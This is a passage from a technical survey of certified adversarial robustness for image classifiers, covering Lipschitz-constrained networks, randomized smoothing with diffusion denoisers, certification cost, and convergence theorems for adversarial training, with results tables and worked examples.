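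The theorem does hold when the image is about twice as wide and high as the kernel. A convolution preserves distances only if multiplying the kernel entry by entry with any shifted copy of itself gives products that sum to zero. If the kernel had more than one nonzero entry, some shift would make only the first and last of them coincide, and the sum would not be zero. The theorem does not rule out convolutions that mix channels, such as those of Trockman and Kolter.

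### Accuracy and training time

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report. The last three columns show certified accuracy at different l2 radii. "Extra images" means that training also used images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
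| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra images helped more than the new architecture did. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at the smallest radius and 12 points at the largest. When both models used extra images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt had almost four times as many parameters as BRONet but led it by less than one point at every radius. Without extra images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on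 a small dataset.

The ImageNet results use a separately trained network for each radius. Each cell in the last two columns gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Training times are for one machine with eight H100 processors.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | not given |
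| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | not given | 52.3% / 40.7% | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes less time per epoch, partly because it trains stably with 16-bit numbers. LipNeXt's gain in certified accuracy depends on the comparison. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt scores 3.6 points higher than BRONet trained on the same data, but only half a point higher than BRONet trained with extra images. At radius 1, it scores 8.2 points higher than LiResNet, an earlier and much smaller network.

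Hu and colleagues also trained networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes to study scaling. At radius 1, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helped up to 64 layers, but going to 128 lowered certified accuracy from 26.9% to 26.8%.

They chose radius 1 because work on randomized smoothing often uses it, but they report no smoothing scores, so their tables don't show which approach certifies more. They object that smoothing's certificates have a small chance of being wrong and take thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. The difference in speed is well supported. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They certified images of 1,024 by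 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds each, about 600 times faster than smoothing, with comparable certificates.

### Why l-infinity needs a different network

An l2 certificate covers an l-infinity budget poorly. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an l2 distance of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. Orthogonal layers do not limit l-infinity distances well either. Rotating the point (1, 1) by 45 degrees can give (1.41, 0), which increases its largest coordinate by 41%. In n dimensions, a rotation can increase the largest coordinate by up to a factor of √n.

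The natural alternative is to limit each neuron's weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. If the activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, every layer then has an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) that such networks cannot robustly compute even a logical "or", whatever their size and whichever activation they apply to each neuron.

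To see why, suppose each of d inputs is 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" if at least one is 1. If all inputs start at 0 and one is switched on, each input changes by 1/d on average over the d possible choices. A neuron's weights total at most 1, so its average change cannot exceed the largest average change in the layer before. By induction, each final score also changes by at most 1/d on average, so the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores changes by at most 2/d on average.

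So for at least one choice, the network must go from a correct "no" to a correct "yes" while that difference changes by at most 2/d. One of the two margins is therefore at most 1/d, which certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d). With 3,072 inputs, that is about 0.04/255. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest example has the same Lipschitz limit and certifies a radius of 1/2, so the loss comes from the architecture rather than the Lipschitz limit.

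Taking the maximum of several inputs also has an l-infinity constant of 1, and it computes "or" directly. Zhang and colleagues' SortNet builds this operation into every neuron. Each neuron adds its own offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sums them with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. With ρ = 0.5 and sorted values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the output is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.525.

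Sorting is slow, so training instead keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, sets the others to zero and takes the maximum. In the example, the maximum is 0.8 half the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time, 0.2 an eighth of the time and otherwise 0. The average is again 0.525.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet had 54.84% clean accuracy, 41.50% accuracy under PGD and 40.39% certified accuracy. An epoch took 14 seconds on one consumer GPU, and certifying the whole test set took 8 seconds. Its certified accuracy is about 4.5 points higher than that of the best ReLU network in the previous section, which took about 10 hours to certify.

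SortNet loses this advantage at smaller budgets. At 2/255, the best SortNet variant certifies 56.94% of the test images, whereas the best ReLU networks certify about 65%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the figures are 18.18% and about 31%. One possible reason is that SortNet is fully connected and so lacks the built-in image structure of a convolutional network. Zhang and colleagues leave designing a convolutional version to future work.

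### Expressiveness and small radii

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* shows that if points of different classes are at least 2ε apart, some classifier with a global Lipschitz limit can certify all of them at radius ε. This generalizes the point made by the nearest-example classifier, and partly answers the common objection that a Lipschitz limit prevents a network from learning complicated functions. However, a given architecture may not be able to represent such a classifier, and training may not find it.

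For l2 networks, Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any function with the same constant on a bounded region, but the proof covers only functions that output a single number. The question remains open for classifiers with many classes, which output a list of scores.

Limiting each layer separately may also be stricter than necessary. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) constrain a whole block of layers together, so a single layer may stretch distances as long as the block does not. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over an earlier layer type on 121 datasets. The datasets were tabular, so the gains may not carry over to vision.

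The certified radii are also small. An l2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each colour value by less than one brightness step. Even the largest LipNeXt model certifies fewer than a quarter of ImageNet images at radius 1.

Generated training images have been the most effective remedy so far. Brau and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points, and cite a study of CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. If that means percentage points and the trend continued, a gain of 30 points would take 64 times as much data. Brau and colleagues conclude that adding data probably cannot improve results indefinitely.

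### Errors in computing the limit

The radius is inversely proportional to L, so an underestimate of L produces false certificates. GloRo estimates each layer's largest singular value by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below and so can underestimate it if stopped too early. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo's reference code that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, but an attack found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than the code had left uncertified.

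Methods that approach the singular value from above avoid this error. Rounding errors are harder to rule out. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, rely on attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Attention compares pieces of the input, called tokens, by multiplying them together, and uses the results to weight each token. The input therefore affects both the values and their weights.

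If two tokens are single numbers, x and y, and all the learned weights equal 1, the first output is a weighted average of x and y, in which the weight on y is 1/(1 + e^(−x(y − x))). At x = 0, the slope of this output with respect to x is 1/2 + y²/4. It is 25.5 when y = 10 and 2,500.5 when y = 100, so no single constant bounds the slope for every y. If the inputs are bounded, a finite constant exists, but it can be far too large to give a useful radius.

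Researchers have replaced the product with a negative squared distance, which has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Others have replaced every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider the existing designs better suited to stabilising training. LipNeXt does not use attention. It takes its overall layout from LiResNet and, like some recent transformer-like image networks, mixes information between positions with a very simple operation, in this case the shift. A shift moves information by the same amount in the same direction for every input, whereas attention can draw on different positions depending on the input.

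## Training for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, including a transformer. It gets its Lipschitz limit by averaging predictions over random noise, so the layers need no constraints. The certificate applies to a new classifier built from the original, which is called the base classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) run the base classifier on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and return the most frequent class.

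### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns its most frequent class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ⁻¹(p) for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The smoothed classifier returns A for every input within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse-normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

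The proof is simplest with two classes. If an adversary shifts the input by δ, the noisy copies follow the same Gaussian, moved by δ. We know only that the base classifier answers A with probability p_A under the original Gaussian. The worst-case classifier consistent with this answers A where the ratio of the shifted density to the original density is lowest, and B everywhere else. For two Gaussians of equal width, this ratio depends only on the position along δ, so the worst-case classifier is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ.

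In the example, that boundary lies 0.64 from x, or 1.28 standard deviations. A shift of 0.3 towards the boundary leaves the centre of the noise 0.34 away from it, and A still gets 75% of the votes. At a shift of 0.64, the centre is on the boundary and the vote is tied. Since this linear classifier fits the known probabilities, no argument that uses only those probabilities can certify a larger radius.

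*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives another proof, similar to the argument for Lipschitz networks. If p(x) is the probability of a class under noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. In the example, each class's value can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the gap of 2.56 between them can shrink by at most 4 per unit, which again gives 0.64.

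### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the program uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class. It then uses 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower bound on that class's probability, at 99.9% confidence, and takes one minus this bound as the upper bound on the runner-up's probability. If the lower bound is one half or less, the program abstains.

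The certified radius grows with the number of samples. If A wins 90% of the vote at σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p_A is 0.775 with 100 samples and 0.897 with 100,000, which gives radii of 0.38 and 0.63. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000, so a large radius requires a large σ.

The theorem is exact, and the only uncertainty comes from estimating p_A. Each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so a test on 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average. When a certificate is correct, no change within the radius alters the smoothed prediction, so the 0.1% is not the share of the adversary's changes that succeed. Some researchers use "probabilistic robustness" for a weaker property, which *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) describes as a cap on the share of nearby inputs that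 the model misclassifies. A model with this property can still have adversarial examples.

A deployed system also has to estimate the majority vote by sampling, and it abstains when the vote counts for the top two classes are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can raise the abstention rate by moving an input to a point inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied, although the certificate still makes a wrong answer there very unlikely.

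### Training on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier correctly labels very noisy images, which ordinary training does not include. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, which is more than 40 times the radius in the example.

Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the training images with their original labels. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy at radius zero of 8.4% after ordinary training and 63.4% after training on noisy images. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

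### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Training on noise teaches the base classifier to handle random changes around each training image, but it does not search for the nearby point where the smoothed classifier does worst. SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, adds that search. Write F(z) for the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class at z. The attack looks for a point x′ within a fixed l2 distance of x that maximises

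−ln( average over noise of F(x′ + noise) )

An earlier, ineffective attack maximised the average of −ln F(x′ + noise) instead. Taking the logarithm before averaging can favour the wrong point. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies, and the correct class gets a probability of 0.4 on both copies at one candidate point, but 0.98 and 0.02 at another. The older attack averages the two losses, which gives 0.92 at the first point and 1.97 at the second, so it chooses the second, where the vote is tied. SmoothAdv takes the loss of the average probability, which is 0.92 at the first point and 0.69 at the second, so it chooses the first, where both votes go to the wrong class.

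For each training image, SmoothAdv draws m noise vectors and uses the resulting noisy copies to estimate the gradient. It takes several attack steps, usually with PGD, then trains the base classifier on copies of the attacked image with the same noise vectors added. The CIFAR-10 experiments used up to eight noise vectors and ten attack steps. At those settings, each image needs 88 forward and backward passes per update, compared with one for training on a single noisy copy. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used one noise vector and one or two attack steps.

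The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at different l2 radii, using the best network for each radius. "Extra data" means the network was pre-trained on ImageNet and also learned from unlabelled images.

| Training method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv, extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

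On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2, with the same 50-layer base network.

Picking the best of many networks for each radius inflates the SmoothAdv results, but gains of 11 to 16 points on 10,000 test images are too large for selection to explain. The SmoothAdv networks are also more robust, not just easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy exceeds the noise-only networks' accuracy under attack, which is an upper estimate of those networks' true robustness.

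Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certified radii. This training makes the classifier robust close to the original image, but the certificate depends on how it classifies noisy images much farther away.

### Why a heuristic can train but not certify

The SmoothAdv attack can miss the worst point, and its gradient estimate is biased. As with the combined losses for ReLU networks, these training flaws cannot invalidate the certificate, which is computed afterwards with newly drawn noise. If the attack was too weak to be useful, the base classifier's predictions under noise are less consistent, so the lower bound on p_A falls and the program returns a smaller radius or abstains.

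A heuristic in the certification step removes the guarantee. Lin and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by approximating the network as linear around the input and deriving an approximate distribution for its output probabilities. They then sample from that distribution to compute a confidence bound. But the bound applies to the approximation, which isn't guaranteed to match the network's real votes.

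Their results suggest that it often does not. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius zero with their method, against 8.4% with direct sampling. Both procedures certify an image only if the top class appears to win more than half the votes. Most of the 85.4% therefore cannot be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier, although they call the method statistically sound.

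### Denoising with a diffusion model

Another way to handle noisy images is to remove the noise before classification. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) did this with a specially trained denoiser and left the classifier unchanged.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a published diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. Diffusion models scale an image by √α before adding noise with variance 1 − α, so the only adjustment needed is to choose α such that

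σ² = (1 − α)/α

On the diffusion model's pixel scale, σ = 0.5 gives α = 0.8. The program multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, denoises it in one step and classifies the result.

Denoising in a single step works better than the usual gradual process, which adds fresh noise at every stage and can introduce details that belong to another class. Training the diffusion model on a wide range of noise levels also helps. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier correctly labeled 72.3% of images denoised by a model trained on the full range, but only 60.1% when the denoiser was trained at that noise level alone.

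With no further training, this combination certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. The best earlier figure was 57%, and the same approach with the specially trained denoiser had reached 33%. At radius 3, the new combination certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best method that trains for noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is because the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very strong.

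Part of the gain came from larger models and more data. The ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million. The team also tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, slightly below the best earlier methods. The approach doesn't require training the classifier for noise, but such training still helps. Fine-tuning the same classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

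Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reintroduced attacks into this fine-tuning. Their method draws random noise for a training image, changes the noise by gradient ascent to make the denoised image harder to classify, and trains the classifier on that denoised image. By default, the attack takes one step. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1, certified accuracy rose from 42.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 46.6%.

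### Results on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy at four l2 radii.

| Method | Samples per image | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise training | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, no further training | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, attacked noise | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

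The last row has the highest figures, but 100 images are too few to measure them precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 82%. On the same benchmark, Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 68% at radius 0.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, so the advantage at that radius could be partly due to chance. The gains at all six radii they tested make it more likely that the improvement is real.

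All three methods certify far more images at radius 1 than the largest LipNeXt network, which reached 22.4%, although LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and much faster to compute.

Each row combines several noise levels, because no single level suits every radius. In the results of Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1, because even a unanimous vote could not certify a radius that large at that noise level. With σ = 1, only 50.0% are certified at radius 0.5, but 29.5% are certified at radius 2.

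*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each input. Doing this without a safeguard would invalidate the theorem, because the adversary's perturbation might also change σ. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list, and certifies that this choice stays constant within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up.

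On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system certified 48.0% of images at radius 1, compared with 41.0% for an earlier method that adapts the noise to each input and 52.4% for a fixed σ of 0.5. At radius 2, the fine-tuned system certified 17.0%, compared with 0% for a fixed σ of 0.5 and 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1. It is a reasonable compromise when one system must cover many radii, but one of the fixed levels did better at every radius compared.

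### The time each certificate takes

Delattre and Cao (2025) write in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* that randomized smoothing usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 samples on a data-centre GPU. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small CIFAR-10 network took 690.9 seconds. Diffusion denoising makes each sample slower. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Even if a whole batch takes only 1.5 seconds, 10,000 samples take about eight minutes.

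A sampling rule that Voracek introduced in 2024 cut certification time from 123.5 seconds to 24.9 seconds in the same comparison, with nearly the same certified accuracy.

A system can also answer without computing a certificate. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 samples and was right on 65% of test images, whereas certifying an image took 110 seconds. The user then knows how often test images could be certified, but has no certified radius for their own input. Sun and colleagues' method took longer than standard smoothing, at 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 14.1.

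### Weak l-infinity certificates in high dimension

As with Lipschitz networks, an l2 radius of r certifies an l-infinity radius of only r/√d for an input with d coordinates. For Gaussian noise, the optimality result implies that the class probabilities alone cannot certify a larger l-infinity radius, because they cannot certify any change outside the l2 ball.

The effect depends on the l-infinity budget. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 0.435, at which Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images with 86.2% clean accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of the best ReLU networks trained on combined losses, although extra training data probably helped. A budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, at which their best networks certified about 25%, well below SortNet's 40.39%. ImageNet images with 224 by 224 pixels have 150,528 coordinates, so the usual budget of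 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table above. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Blum and colleagues doubt that random smoothing can certify high-dimensional images in the l-infinity norm.

Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose each pixel becomes a block of 16 identical pixels. Averaging each block divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so a classifier that does this can use four times the σ and certify four times the l2 radius. Since √d also grows fourfold, the certified l-infinity radius stays the same. Higher resolution alone therefore need not weaken the l-infinity certificate, but this argument assumes that the added pixels are redundant.

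### Unequal effects across classes

Smoothing can produce a classifier that never predicts a class occupying a small region, even if the base classifier is perfect. Suppose the input is a single number, and the correct label is A between −0.5 and 0.5 and B everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, A gets 68% of the votes at the centre of its region. At σ = 1, it gets only 38% there, so the smoothed classifier predicts B for every input and misclassifies only inputs from class A. The certified accuracies in this section are averages over all classes, so they do not show how much this happens with real images.

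Training on noise can reduce the problem if there are few other examples near the small class. If the nearest real examples of B are at −2 and 2, the base classifier can learn to classify every point between −1 and 1 as A. At σ = 1, A then gets 68% of the votes at the centre. Using a smaller σ for inputs in small regions could also help. When examples of the two classes are close together, less noise is the only remedy, and it lowers the largest radius that the vote can certify.

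## Theorems about the training process itself

Theorems about the training process address why training produced a robust model and whether it would work on other data, which a certificate does not. These theorems are hard to prove for two reasons. The attack may miss the worst permitted change, and a network's loss is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent may settle on a poor model. The convergence guarantee for the Wasserstein penalty overcomes only the first difficulty. It shows that training levels off, but not that it ends at a good model. Stronger results exist for linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer, and networks far wider than any in use.

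### Linear classifiers with wrong labels

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst permitted change to an input. If the loss is convex, the worst-case loss is also convex in the weights, and gradient descent can get as close to its minimum as desired. But a low average loss does not guarantee few errors, especially when some labels are wrong.

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) bounded the errors on new data in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*. They allowed any pattern of wrong labels but assumed that the inputs do not cluster near any plane, which holds for Gaussian data. Let OPT be the lowest robust error that any linear classifier can reach. For l2 changes, adversarial training on cross-entropy gives a robust error of at most a constant times √OPT, ignoring logarithmic factors. If OPT is 1%, that is 10% times the constant. Training on an S-shaped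 loss improves the bound to a constant times OPT. An S-shaped loss limits how much one mislabelled input far from the boundary can add to the total, whereas cross-entropy sets no limit.

The l-infinity bounds are much weaker because they grow with the number of coordinates d. For cross-entropy, the bound is d^(1/4)√OPT + d^(1/2)OPT, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates and OPT at 1%, this comes to 130%, which guarantees nothing. The bound for the S-shaped loss is about 7.4% under the same assumptions.

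Zou and colleagues justify the assumption about the inputs with a 2016 hardness result by Daniely, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that gets within a constant factor of OPT on arbitrary data, even with no adversary. Daniely assumed that certain random XOR formulas are hard to refute. The result does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutations of that hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 do not affect it. None of the training guarantees in this section depends on the hypothesis either.

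Purely random label noise is easier to handle. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) shows that an efficient algorithm can learn a robust linear classifier for any distribution of inputs if each label flips independently with a fixed probability.

### Which classifier training picks

When a linear classifier can separate the data even after every permitted change, many classifiers have no robust training errors. Gradient descent still tends toward one of them, and researchers call this tendency its implicit bias.

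*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives an example with two training inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1. Ordinary training moves the weights towards the direction (0.89, 0.45), which maximizes the boundary's straight-line distance from the data. Adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 0.25 moves them towards (1, 0), because the adversary can reduce the first input's second coordinate to zero. The ordinarily trained classifier withstands l-infinity changes of up to 0.42, and the adversarially trained one withstands up to 0.5.

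Li and colleagues proved in 2020 that adversarial training converges to this robust direction, but only for step sizes of order e^(−√d), up to a constant in the exponent. With 3,072 coordinates and that constant equal to 1, the step size would be about 10⁻²⁴. Feng and Paudice prove convergence for any constant step size. Convergence is still very slow, because the distance from the limiting direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t after t steps. That ratio is roughly 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

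They also prove that no convergence rate for the loss holds across all datasets. For any number of steps T above a threshold, some dataset keeps the loss above a fixed constant at step T, whatever the step size. This dataset consists of one input with a single large coordinate and 16T⁴ tiny ones. The adversary can reverse the sign of each tiny coordinate, so gradient descent pushes that coordinate's weight towards zero, overshoots and pushes it back. Together, these overshoots outweigh the progress on the large coordinate. For T = 1,000, the input needs 16 trillion coordinates, so the result has little bearing on ordinary images. On any fixed dataset that meets the separation condition, the loss falls at a rate of about 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

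Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, in experiments on deep networks. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it also rose at first, but then drifted downwards while oscillating. They prove a similar effect only for a model with two parameters.

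Ordinary gradient descent also tends to enlarge margins, so long enough training might produce robustness without any attacks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, show that this can be very slow. They study two ReLUs and two training points, at −1 and 1, where the most robust boundary is at 0. For almost every initialization, the boundary's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks like 1/ln t. At that rate, a boundary 0.1 away after a thousand steps would still be 0.05 away after about a million.

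### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, analyse both the attack and the training of a network with one hidden layer. The network uses leaky ReLUs, which compute max(αz, z) and so multiply a negative z by α instead of setting it to zero. Training changes only the hidden layer, and every output weight stays at κ or −κ. The analysis assumes that a linear classifier can separate the two classes with every input at least γ from its boundary. The adversary may move an input by an l2 distance of up to ν, which must be less than γ.

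The 0/1 loss is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on it. Mianjy and Arora argue that an attack should instead maximise a lower bound, because raising an upper bound need not cause an error. They get one by turning the graph of the cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−m)), half a turn about the origin. The reflected loss at margin m is

−ln(1 + e^m)

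The table compares the two. The steepness is the amount by which the loss rises per unit of lost margin.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | Its steepness | Reflected loss | Its steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | −0.127 | 0.119 |

With two classes, cross-entropy and the reflected loss both rise whenever the margin falls, so the same input maximizes both. Reflection changes only the size of the attack's steps. Cross-entropy is almost flat when the network classifies an input correctly with high confidence, which is where an attack must lower the margin the most. The reflected loss is steep there and flattens once the attack has succeeded.

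The convergence proof tracks the distance between the attack's current point and a successful adversarial input. Because the network has no bias terms, its gradient at the current point gives the margin at the target exactly, except for the effect of hidden neurons that switch state between the two points. The reflected loss is concave in the margin, so each small step brings the attack closer to the target as long as the attack's loss is well short of the target's. The starting distance is at most ν, so the attack's loss must soon approach the target's. Cross-entropy is convex in the margin, which would reverse the inequality that the proof gets from concavity.

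For the weights, the proof adapts a classical argument about the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Since ν is less than γ, every attacked input stays on the correct side of the separating boundary by at least γ − ν. Each update on a difficult input therefore moves the weights towards a good solution. The length of the weight vector grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so there cannot be too many large updates. The argument does not require a wide network or a special starting point.

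The bound on the number of steps grows like 1/((γ − ν)²α²ε²), where ε is the target error. In the linear case (α = 1), with inputs of length at most 1, γ = 0.2, ν = 0.1 and a permitted robust error of 10%, the bound is about 6.2 million training steps, compared with 1.3 million when ν = 0.

### What the theorem leaves out

Unless α = 1, the theorem does not cover many successful attacks. An error counts only if some permitted change pushes the margin below −β, where the margin is computed after scaling the hidden weights to a total length of 1. For m hidden neurons, β must be at least 2ν(1 − α)κ√m.

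However, a change of length ν can lower the scaled margin by at most νκ√m. If α is below one half, the threshold exceeds this amount, so the theorem counts only inputs that the network already misclassifies without an attack. For example, with κ√m = 1, ν = 0.1 and α = 0.1, β must be at least 0.18. An attack that lowers the margin from 0.01 to −0.09 then causes a misclassification that the theorem does not count.

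Mianjy and Arora note that a small enough κ allows any β above zero. But reducing κ shrinks every margin in the same proportion, so the theorem still doesn't cover the same attacks. The printed proof also assumes that two points in a ball of radius ν are at most ν apart, but they can be up to 2ν apart. Correcting this doubles the threshold, and the problem then affects every α below three quarters.

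A more useful supporting lemma implies that, for any width and any α above zero, training reaches a network whose error on new data under the training attack is at most 2ε. The lemma holds for any attack within the budget. With an exact attack, it would guarantee robustness on separable data, although a linear classifier would be enough for such data.

In experiments on handwritten 0s and 1s, reflection made no difference to attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, because the two losses' gradients have the same signs. It made a large difference to l2 attacks, which depend on the gradient's size. Against an ordinarily trained network, PGD caused errors on 0.3% of test images with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with 16 attack steps gave 48.9% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss and 48.8% with a reflected one.

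### Separate objectives for attack and training

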